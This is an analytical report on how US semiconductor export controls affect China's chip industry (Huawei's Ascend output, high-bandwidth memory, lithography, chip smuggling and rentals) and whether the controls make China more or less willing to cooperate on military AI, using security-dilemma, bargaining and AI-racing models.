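The evidence is more consistent for companies that supply the sanctioned ones. Crosignani and colleagues found that sanctioned Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers partly by turning to new Chinese ones. Non-American suppliers not bound by the controls also earned more, which fits the rise in European and Japanese equipment sales to China. The American suppliers together lost about $130 billion in market value and did not find replacement customers within three years.

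Patents show a similar pattern. Cao and colleagues used citations to map which technical fields draw on which others. They found that Chinese companies patented modestly more in fields that the sanctioned ones draw on, and less in fields that draw on the sanctioned ones. For example, controls on chips might encourage work on chipmaking materials but hold back products that need good chips. The increase in related patents among suppliers after the 2007 rule also fits this pattern.

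A Chinese supplier gains a customer that previously preferred American products, and can use the income and the customer's feedback to improve its products. Controls could plausibly speed up domestic technology in this way even while they shrink the listed companies. But a new supplier relationship does not show that the Chinese product is as good as the one it replaced, because the customer may have had no better choice.

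### Open AI code after US policy events

Controls might also change how Chinese developers build AI. Developers who expect to lose access to American chips or services have more reason to use models and software that they can copy, modify and run themselves.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted "forks" on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a user makes to work on it. The researchers studied the five weeks on either side of four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the additional controls of December 2024. Weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by an average of 0.143 per project in the group they associated with China and 0.012 in the group they associated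 with the United States. The gap was widest around the events that directly restricted computing power.

The researchers did not know where the users were, so they assigned each fork to a country by time of day. Forks made before 18:00 counted as Chinese and later ones as American, which gives the Chinese group 18 hours and the American group only six. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the study does too, its Chinese group includes the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York, while its American group starts in the early afternoon in New York. An increase in interest among German or Indian programmers would then count as Chinese.

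The two numbers are also increases in counts, not percentages. A group that covers three times as many hours probably starts with more forks, so the same percentage growth would produce a larger increase. That alone would not easily explain a twelvefold difference, but the study does not show how much of the difference comes from China.

Other events may have contributed. The CHIPS Act mostly subsidized American industry and did not restrict China's access to AI chips. DeepSeek released its V3 model within five weeks of the December 2024 controls, and a popular new model attracts copying regardless of US policy. Jin and colleagues compared language-model projects with other software to account for general changes in GitHub activity, but this does not account for a surge of interest in language models in particular.

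They also found that China's output of papers on efficient AI, such as methods for shrinking models or using less memory, grew relative to America's after the 2022 controls. One would expect this if Chinese researchers were short of computing power. But the measure is the difference between the two countries' paper counts, so a general expansion of Chinese AI research would produce the same result. Companies with plenty of chips also have a reason to pursue efficiency, because it lowers their costs.

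### From patents to chipmaking

Even a sound estimate of patents or R&D is weak evidence of whether China can make better chips. A patent protects an idea, but a chip factory needs thousands of process steps to work together reliably and cheaply. The count in the 2007 study also includes utility models, a type of patent for smaller improvements that Chinese officials grant without a full examination. Liu and colleagues still found an increase when they counted only invention patents that the authorities later granted, so the extra applications were not all trivial. They do not determine whether the additional research led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

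The 2007 rule also left companies with alternatives. Affected firms' imports of controlled goods from countries other than the United States did not change significantly in value. Their total imports of these goods fell by about 55%, which left much of the supply in place. A company could keep operating with European or Japanese parts while it developed its own, and could take those parts apart to learn how they worked. China has no such alternative to ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines.

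The lack of a substitute could encourage or discourage innovation, because it increases the reward for inventing one but also makes the task harder. A Chinese company that wants to replace an EUV machine needs a light source, mirrors and measuring systems that few firms anywhere can make. The 2007 results are therefore a better guide to etching tools, chemicals and simpler components than to EUV.

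China has also restricted its own exports. In 2010, during a dispute with Japan over islands in the East China Sea, it cut its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. According to Albertson and colleagues, Alfaro and colleagues (2025) found that innovation and exports then surged outside China in industries that use a lot of rare earths. Liu and colleagues add that the cuts encouraged alternative sources of supply. Innovating around a restriction is therefore not unique to China or its system of state support.

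Foreign companies could respond to the rare earth cuts by using less of the metals or buying from mines elsewhere. Their innovation did not end their dependence on China. China still refined most of the world's rare earths in 2025, when it used new export controls on them as leverage in its trade dispute with the United States.

Future studies of the 2022 chip controls will also have to account for the AI boom. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 large chip companies in the United States and allied countries. Those that said the October 2022 controls had affected them increased R&D by 68% over the next two years, compared with 27% for the others. A simple difference-in-differences calculation would suggest that losing Chinese sales raised their R&D growth by 41 percentage points. CSIS's more likely explanation is that the affected companies grew faster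 because they sold the products AI data centers needed. Chinese designers of AI chips have also had a surge in demand since 2022, so comparing them with makers of ordinary chips would have the same problem.

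## How far has China replaced the chips and tools it cannot buy?

China can now design its own AI chips, make them in large numbers and run most AI models on them. In late 2026 its best chips were about four years behind Nvidia's, and many contained memory or processors made abroad. Its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was small but growing fast, and it had no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine that could make chips. Chinese AI companies therefore still did much of their most demanding work on American hardware.

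### Chip design

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, and its main product for 2026 is the Ascend 950. Epoch AI calculates that the 950 has about half the computing performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and about a seventh that of the B300, a current Nvidia chip. The 950 has a total processing performance (TPP), a measure used in the US rules, of about 8,000, compared with 15,824 for the H100.

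The 950 is also weaker than the chip it replaces, the 910C, as the Council on Foreign Relations predicted from Huawei's published plans. Epoch AI's figures imply that the 910C has about 80% of an H100's performance. The 950 is probably weaker because Huawei changed manufacturers. TSMC made many of the 910C's processors, after Huawei got around US controls by buying about $500 million of silicon wafers through the company Sophgo. The 950 depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and Huawei shrank each of its two processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters.

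Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. If 70% of dies measuring 137 square millimeters work, which is Epoch AI's assumption for a Huawei phone chip, then the share of larger dies that work at the same defect rate is:

working share = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

That gives a yield of 18% for a die of 665 square millimeters and 35% for one of 400. Huawei gave up performance to get more usable chips from each wafer.

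Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The table shows how many H100s would provide the same computing performance.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | about 340,000 |
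| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | about 40,000 |

Huawei's expected output for the year equals about 880,000 H100s in computing performance, slightly less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, contributes only about 0.7% of Nvidia's output. These percentages would be lower if the comparison included other American designers. The split between Huawei's chips is uncertain, especially the part that depends on smuggling, but even at the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's total is only 6% of Nvidia's.

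If Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing per dollar but no more memory bandwidth per dollar. The gap in value is therefore smaller for running finished models, where bandwidth matters most, than for training them.

Huawei also compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a system due in late 2026 will link 8,192. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with the others at full speed. That is impractical with thousands of chips, so in Huawei's largest systems distant chips share connections that can become congested. Programmers have to arrange the work so that most data moves between nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works.

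Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, are also gaining business, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). They add to China's total chip output but compete with Huawei for scarce Chinese memory.

### Production at SMIC

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage until 2030, because SMIC must print fine patterns in repeated passes with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%.

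China is adding capacity faster than it is improving quality. Geopolitechs cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that Huawei was building three chip factories whose combined capacity would exceed SMIC's output on comparable lines at the time. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* cites a September 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million AI processor dies in 2026. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips with two dies each, or about 3 million dies. Most of those dies are smaller than the 910C's, but Huawei still seems to have beaten its plan.

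For the longer term, Huawei is counting on stacking processor layers, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimeter and uses 41% less power. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger and hotter, and Huawei does not plan to stack them until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack denser layers in 2028.

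Export controls can redirect innovation, in this case toward chip stacking, which offers a way around the lack of EUV machines. Stacking is Huawei's most ambitious domestic technology, but it still needs foreign bonding tools, which the controls mostly do not cover. The Dutch company Besi, which makes such tools, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year.

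### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output more than any other component in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the US controls of December 2024. Huawei used much of its share in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026. After that, Chinese chip designers will depend on domestic producers and smugglers.

The main domestic producer is CXMT, whose HBM is about two generations behind that of the South Korean leaders. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates how many silicon wafers CXMT can start each month for HBM:

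| Date | HBM wafers per month |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

This would be a twentyfold increase in three years, but Huawei would gain little on Nvidia. Two factors determine the gap in computing output when Huawei uses only Chinese HBM:

output gap = gap in usable memory × gap in computing performance per unit of memory

For 2026, Epoch AI estimates a 73-fold gap in memory and a 2.7-fold gap in performance, which makes Nvidia's output nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, it expects the memory gap to fall to 11-fold but the performance gap to rise to 9-fold as Nvidia's chips improve, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much. Even if China's production of high-bandwidth memory grew 18-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in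 2028.

### Lithography

China is furthest behind in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen, including former ASML employees, had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The engineers had particular difficulty with precision optics, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss.

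ASML's history suggests that the remaining work is hard. It built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but customers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019. Chinese engineers already know that the design works, and some of them helped build it. Still, a factory needs machines that print well over a hundred wafers an hour, day after day. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

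The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. A reliable Chinese immersion machine would matter sooner than an EUV one, because it would protect SMIC's existing production against a ban on Dutch sales and servicing.

### Software

Programmers use a set of Nvidia tools called CUDA to make AI models run efficiently on Nvidia chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

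Running finished models is easier. DeepSeek has since optimized its V4 model for Huawei chips, and The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei wants its chips to be able to run every AI model. Huawei has also published much of CANN's code and changed the 950's design to make it easier to program.

The controls may well speed up progress in CANN, Huawei's software for programming its AI chips. Nvidia improved its equivalent, CUDA, partly by fixing problems that leading AI companies found. Chinese laboratories had little reason to help Huawei in this way while they could buy Nvidia chips, but they have more reason to now that those chips are scarce. However, Epoch AI judges that CANN is still years behind CUDA, and Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

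### Where Chinese laboratories get their computing power

Huawei's output is only part of the chip supply available to Chinese companies. According to Epoch AI, in 2024 about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, Huawei made about 200,000 of its 910B chips, and smugglers brought in tens of thousands of more powerful Nvidia chips. If all the legal imports had been H20s, they would have had the computing performance of about 150,000 H100s, but more memory bandwidth than that many H100s.

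Lawful imports then fell sharply. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported in June that Huawei and other Chinese companies were overtaking Nvidia in their home market. By July Li put the domestic share of China's AI chip market above 50%, with Nvidia still dominant in training the most advanced models. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the share to rise much higher. A rising share doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese companies are making more chips, because it also rises when Nvidia sells less.

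Diverted chips are a large source too. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its supporting equipment, that would power roughly a million H100s. This is the highest estimate of diversion cited here, and much of the data behind it is private.

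Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of the difference exists because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records its next destination, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Some of these servers are ordinary ones that need no license. But those shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000–450,000 each on average, which is typical of machines with eight advanced AI chips.

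Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips. If the chips were all Nvidia B200s, they would match the computing performance of about 500,000 H100s, or more than half of Huawei's output for the year. The true figure could be lower, since some of the servers may be ordinary, or higher, since chips can reach China by other routes.

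Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad, a practice that became more popular after the United States cracked down on smuggling in late 2025. There is no reliable public figure for the total, but the experience of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, suggests that renting is important. Parekh (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI* that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centers outside China and relied on it to train Kimi K3 in 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that an American official had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips for the model. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Renting, unlike smuggling, was generally lawful at the time.

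Demand for computing power exceeds all these supplies. Moonshot stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscribers in July 2026 because it lacked the chips to serve them (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

### What laboratories expect after the remote-access rule

Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It has already given up a planned $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia. Another company, Z.AI, had hoped to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters by the end of 2026, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

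Chips are only one cause of these delays. Chinese companies have also relied on distillation, which means training models on the answers of better American ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made this harder since September 2026. That is partly why Z.AI's model was already late. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Parekh traces a nine-month estimate to DeepSeek researchers, who put the current gap at three to six months and expected it to widen if American companies stopped distillation completely. They made the estimate in October, before the remote-access rule existed, so it is not a forecast of the rule's effect.

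Chinese companies also adapt by making their models more efficient. In November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is based on a model with 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models three or four times larger. Greater efficiency helps Chinese laboratories do more with the chips they have, but American laboratories can adopt many of the same methods, especially when Chinese companies publish them.

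### China's own restrictions on American chips

Beijing has deliberately worsened its chip shortage to support domestic suppliers. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. In September the internet regulator told leading technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*.

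China gave up little raw computing performance by refusing the H20, which had less than a fifth of the 910C's. It gives up more by refusing the H200, which has about twice the computing performance of Huawei's newest chip and more memory bandwidth, and which China could have imported in large numbers. Yet Reuters reported in January 2026 that customs officials had told agents the H200 was not permitted, and Beijing had still not approved imports in June. Nvidia announced on November 17 that it was halting all sales to China.

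The government has also reserved part of the market for Chinese products. The *South China Morning Post* reported in August 2025 that publicly owned data centers had to get more than half of their chips from domestic suppliers, a requirement that began with guidelines in Shanghai in 2024. In November 2025, Reuters reported that new data centers with state funding could use only domestic AI chips.

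A similar quota applies to chipmaking tools. Reuters reported in December 2025 that companies seeking approval for new chip production must show that at least half of their equipment will be Chinese. The government has not published this rule, and officials relax it for advanced production lines that need tools China cannot make.

### Faster effort

China wanted a self-reliant chip industry long before the American controls. It set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, set targets for domestic suppliers to provide 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

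China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. The amount raised grew by 47% over the first five years and 69% over the next five. This is consistent with funding accelerating after 2022, but three funds are too few to establish a trend, and a government committed to the industry might have spent more even without the controls. Huawei has also received billions of dollars in state grants since the controls began, and its chip revenue is expected to reach $12 billion in 2026, according to Fox News' *China's routing of Biden in chip war with US* (2026).

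China's effort to replace foreign chips and tools became more urgent after 2019, when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List and the Netherlands stopped EUV exports to China. The EUV project described by Reuters grew out of a government drive that began around then, and recruiters offered foreign-trained engineers signing bonuses of $420,000 or more. China would not need to build its own EUV machine if ASML could sell it one, so the project is among the clearest cases of the controls causing additional development work.

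The most important change may have been that Chinese suppliers gained customers. A chip factory risks expensive failures when it tries an unproven tool, but a toolmaker cannot improve its product without factories that use it. A former employee of the Chinese toolmaker Naura told Reuters that SMIC preferred American equipment and gave Chinese companies little chance until the controls left it no choice. Chinese chip designers also struggled to win customers who could buy from Nvidia. Statistical studies that find gains among the suppliers of sanctioned companies are consistent with this.

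Beijing's quotas and import restrictions now protect this market even when Washington loosens its rules, so it is harder to attribute all of Chinese suppliers' gains since 2025 to US export controls. Beijing might have imposed the quotas without those controls, but losing foreign suppliers gave it a strong argument for them.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chip production grew as the controls tightened, and Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reports a similar conclusion. But global demand for AI chips also rose sharply during those years, and some of the growth depended on foreign parts. The 910C, which drove Huawei's output in 2025, relied on processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

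### Has the technology arrived sooner?

For the most advanced AI chips, China's extra effort has not yet outweighed the loss of foreign tools, parts and knowledge. In August 2019 Huawei released its first Ascend 910, made by TSMC. Huawei rated it at 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, twice the rating of Nvidia's best data-center chip at the time. Nvidia retook the lead within a year, but Huawei was close behind. Huawei then lost access to TSMC in 2020, and by 2026 its newest chip was about four years behind. Specifications don't fully measure a chip, but a change this large is hard to explain without the controls.

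SMIC has not closed its gap with TSMC either. It began mass production of 14-nanometer chips in 2019, about four years after TSMC's comparable process. Its 7-nanometer chips appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, five years after TSMC's. SMIC might have fallen further behind without state support, but the record shows no sign that it caught up faster after the controls began.

The case that export controls sped up China's progress is stronger for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese designers had little reason to rely on CXMT until they lost access to South Korean HBM in December 2024, and CXMT's planned twentyfold expansion began soon afterwards. Reuters reported that CXMT had made samples by May 2024, so the controls did not start the effort, but they probably brought mass production forward. They probably did the same for etching, cleaning and deposition tools, where Chinese companies already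 had workable products and mainly lacked customers. China has certainly increased its effort on EUV lithography, but it has no finished machine by which to judge the result.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, offers a way to estimate what acceleration would be worth to China. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. These are its projections for 2030:

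| US policy | Weak growth in Chinese chip production | Strong growth in Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with rentals through American cloud companies | US has 5 times as much | US has 3 times as much |
| Strict enforcement on rentals, smuggling and H200s | US has 17 times as much | US has 5 times as much |

If the acceleration claim were entirely right, China's chip production would grow strongly under strict controls and weakly under looser ones. The United States would still have about five times as much computing power as China in 2030 under either policy, because the extra Chinese production would only make up for the lost imports and rentals by then. Before 2030, China would be worse off under strict controls. In 2027 the American advantage would be twelvefold under strict enforcement and sevenfold under the looser policy. If strict controls failed to stimulate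 production, China would be much further behind in 2030 as well.

These projections are rounded, depend on many assumptions, and stop in 2030. The two cases that end with the same fivefold gap would leave China in different positions. With looser controls, American companies would own much of China's computing power, and Washington could still cut off China's access to it. After years of strict controls, more of the chips and factories would be Chinese, so Washington would have less to withhold.

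## Why might chip controls make a rival less willing to cooperate, or more?

Chip controls could make Beijing less willing to limit military AI by making Washington look hostile, by giving Chinese diplomats a concession to demand in return, or by making Beijing fear that it will always be in second place. They could also make it more willing, since a country falling behind has more to gain from mutual restraint. Or they could make no difference, if the two governments keep the subjects separate. Most of these arguments come from research on missiles, navies and sanctions that predates the October 2022 rule, so they are still hypotheses when applied to China.

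### Signals of hostile intent

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one state's attempt to make itself safer makes another less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with ordinary life, where a homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. Britain needed a large navy before the First World War to protect its shipping, but the same ships could seize German colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended.

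Washington aims the chip controls at China's armed forces, but they also raise costs for carmakers and hospitals, so Chinese leaders cannot easily tell whether Washington wants to hold back the military or the whole economy. The controls also cost American companies billions of dollars in sales, which makes hostile intent more believable, because governments rarely give up so much over a minor concern.

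A government that thinks its own motives are obvious can make matters worse by treating any objection as proof of guilt. Jervis illustrates this with a 1949 Senate hearing at which Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the NATO treaty threatened only aggressors, and Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary. American officials who see the chip controls as purely defensive could likewise take Chinese protests as evidence of military ambition.

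In Jervis's account, a state's willingness to cooperate depends on what it gains if both sides cooperate or if it cheats, what it loses if the other side cheats or both refuse, and how likely it thinks the other side is to cooperate. Controls could make Beijing think Washington is less likely to keep an agreement. They could also make being cheated more damaging, because a country short of chips would find it harder to catch up afterwards. Some American analysts applied this logic in reverse around 1960, when they argued that both superpowers would benefit if the Soviet Union made its missiles harder to destroy.

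Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that states can reassure each other through costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Easing the chip controls could be such a signal and help restore lost trust, because the United States would be giving up an advantage. But American companies profit from selling H200 chips, so Beijing can explain the January 2026 policy change without assuming any goodwill.

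Chip controls matter less to cooperation if China's aims conflict with those of the United States anyway. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order rather than stabilize it. If so, Beijing would refuse serious limits with or without chip controls. Jervis also warns against mistaking an aggressor for a state acting out of fear, as Britain did with Hitler's Germany. Still, Trachtenberg's argument applies better to binding limits than to modest steps, since China agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

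### Chokepoints and issue linkage

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how commercial networks give some governments power over others. Companies tend to converge on a few central suppliers or services because these are cheap and efficient. A government with legal authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access (the "chokepoint effect").

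A country can exploit its control of a hub only if it has suitable laws and agencies. With its allies' help, the United States could monitor SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, and cut countries off from it. On the internet, it could collect information through American companies but had no legal means to make them exclude other countries. In the chip industry, the hubs include Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the foreign direct product rule gives Washington legal authority over much of what they sell.

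Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly. By his estimate, Nvidia has more than 85% of the AI chip market and China does roughly 90% of rare earth refining, so the United States and China can each hurt the other.

Farrell and Newman expect targeted states to withdraw from the network, build alternatives or look for chokepoints of their own. They point to 2018, when Washington cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from American suppliers and Beijing apparently began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. This example supports the claim that controls speed up China's technological development, but it does not explain why China would refuse to discuss military AI.

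One explanation is issue linkage, which means making cooperation on one subject depend on concessions on another. Jervis notes that when both sides value a relationship, the one that can credibly threaten to disrupt it can demand more. French President Charles de Gaulle did this successfully when he threatened to break up the European Common Market. If Washington wants a channel for reporting AI incidents more than Beijing does, Beijing can ask for chips in return.

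Refusing to meet is also an easy way for Beijing to retaliate. It can cancel a meeting today and reschedule it next month, whereas a ban on rare earth exports costs Chinese companies money and encourages customers to find other suppliers. But the refusal may achieve little. If Washington does not much care about the talks, or knows that Beijing wants them too, it has no reason to make concessions to keep them. Beijing might then save its demands about chips for trade negotiations, where it can use rare earths as leverage.

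Washington can use linkage too, by offering to ease the controls if China accepts limits on military AI. The controls could then help produce an agreement that would otherwise have been impossible. This may not work, for two reasons. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, found statistical support for the idea that targets concede less when they expect frequent conflict with the country applying the pressure. A concession to a long-term rival may strengthen that rival for the next dispute and invite further demands. Jervis argues that coercion tends to fail unless it makes a breakdown in cooperation the worst outcome for the target. Otherwise the target can refuse, and may conclude that the other side is aggressive.

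The leverage also shrinks with time. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War technology controls and their lessons for China policy, argues that targets adapt while the countries enforcing the controls grow less united. This implies that Washington would get more for its controls if it traded them early, before Chinese companies had good substitutes.

### Fixed inferiority or a brake on the leader

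A state that is behind may suspect that a limit on weapons is meant to keep it behind. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that this suspicion is often reasonable. Governments have sought arms control for disarmament and stability, but also to gain an advantage, either by placing stricter limits on a rival or by setting equal limits on weapons that matter more to the rival. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain limited Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten allowed to each of them.

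Export controls could worsen this fear. If the United States first restricted China's chip supply and then proposed to freeze each country's computing power, the freeze would make a temporary shortage permanent. Even a promise of equal treatment would not help much, because equal percentage cuts would preserve the American lead.

But a limit on computing power also restrains the country that is ahead. Suppose an agreement allowed the United States no more than five times China's computing power. Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 range from a threefold to a 17-fold American advantage. China would gain little from the agreement if it expected a threefold gap, but a great deal if it expected a 17-fold one.

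China's willingness to accept a cap therefore depends more on how it expects the gap to change than on how large the gap is now. Chinese leaders have a reason to wait and negotiate from a stronger position later if they believe the controls have sped up their own chip industry, but a reason to seek limits now if they believe the controls are working as Washington intends.

*Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) offers another reason for delay. Repeated dealings can help states keep an agreement, because each can punish the other's cheating later. But the longer an agreement will last, the more its terms matter, so both sides bargain harder over them. A Chinese refusal could reflect an opening position rather than a lack of interest.

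These concerns apply much more to caps on what a country can build than to talks. A country that fears permanent inferiority has little reason to refuse the AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in September 2026, since neither would impose such caps.

### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Two states compete for something worth 100, such as influence over a region, and the weaker state would lose 200 in a serious military AI accident. A deal would reduce the risk of an accident but also slow the weaker state's military programs, so that state would get a slightly smaller share of the 100.

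| Outcome for the weaker state | Expected share | Accident risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 40% | 15% | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Deal, and the stronger state complies | 35% | 5% | 35 − 10 = 25 |
| Deal, but the stronger state cheats | 25% | 15% | 25 − 30 = −5 |

The weaker state should accept if the deal is worth at least as much on average as having no deal. That depends on how likely it thinks the stronger state is to comply:

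minimum chance of compliance = (no deal − cheated deal) ÷ (honored deal − cheated deal)

With these numbers, the minimum is 15 ÷ 30, or 50%. If the weaker state puts the chance of compliance at 60%, it values the deal at 13 (0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 5) and accepts.

Now suppose the stronger state imposes chip controls, which cut the weaker state's share without a deal from 40% to 35%. No deal is now worth only 5, and the minimum chance of compliance falls to 33%. If the weaker state's trust stayed at 60%, it would want the deal more than before. But if the controls also convince it that the stronger state is hostile, and its trust falls to 30%, the deal is worth only 4, so it refuses, even though the controls have left it worse off without a deal.

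The result also depends on whether the deal would protect the weaker state from the controls. If the controls reduced its share by five percentage points in all three outcomes, it would still need to be at least 50% sure of compliance to accept the deal, and any loss of trust would only make it less willing. It would need to be more confident if it expected to catch up. If it thought its new chip industry would eventually give it a 50% share without a deal, and the deal's terms stayed the same, it would need to be 83% sure of compliance.

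The stronger state has to agree too. Suppose it gets the rest of the prize and would also lose 200 in an accident. Before the controls, an honored deal would improve its position by 25, from 30 to 55. Afterwards it would gain only 20, because the controls have already raised the share it gets without a deal to 65%. The weaker state's gain rises from 15 to 20. Controls can therefore make Beijing more interested in an agreement and Washington less interested. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes the underlying tension between the shared benefits of cooperation and each side's desire for the best possible position.

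### Racing

Controls might also encourage both countries to develop AI faster and less carefully. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this danger, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also the probability that its AI will work without causing a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score on this measure:

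score = capability − safety

Enmity also runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a team does not mind if a rival succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team settles on this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

leader's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity

For example, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.3, which would make overtaking worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 to the second team (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking.

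Chip controls could increase both the American lead and the enmity. If they widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 and left enmity at 0.5, safety would rise to 0.9 and the risk of disaster would fall to 10%. If enmity also doubled, to 1, safety would drop to 0.45 and the risk would rise to 55%. In this version of the model, controls reduce the danger only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity.

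The model assumes a single prize for whoever finishes first, but armed forces adopt many AI systems over many years. It also describes what happens without an agreement, so it does not directly predict whether a rival would sign one. Racing could make governments reluctant to accept safety rules that slow them down, but it also makes an agreement more valuable. Suppose that, in the bargaining example, racing after the controls raised the accident risk to 20% unless the stronger state complied with a deal. The weaker state would then accept the deal even if it thought the chance of compliance was only 25%.

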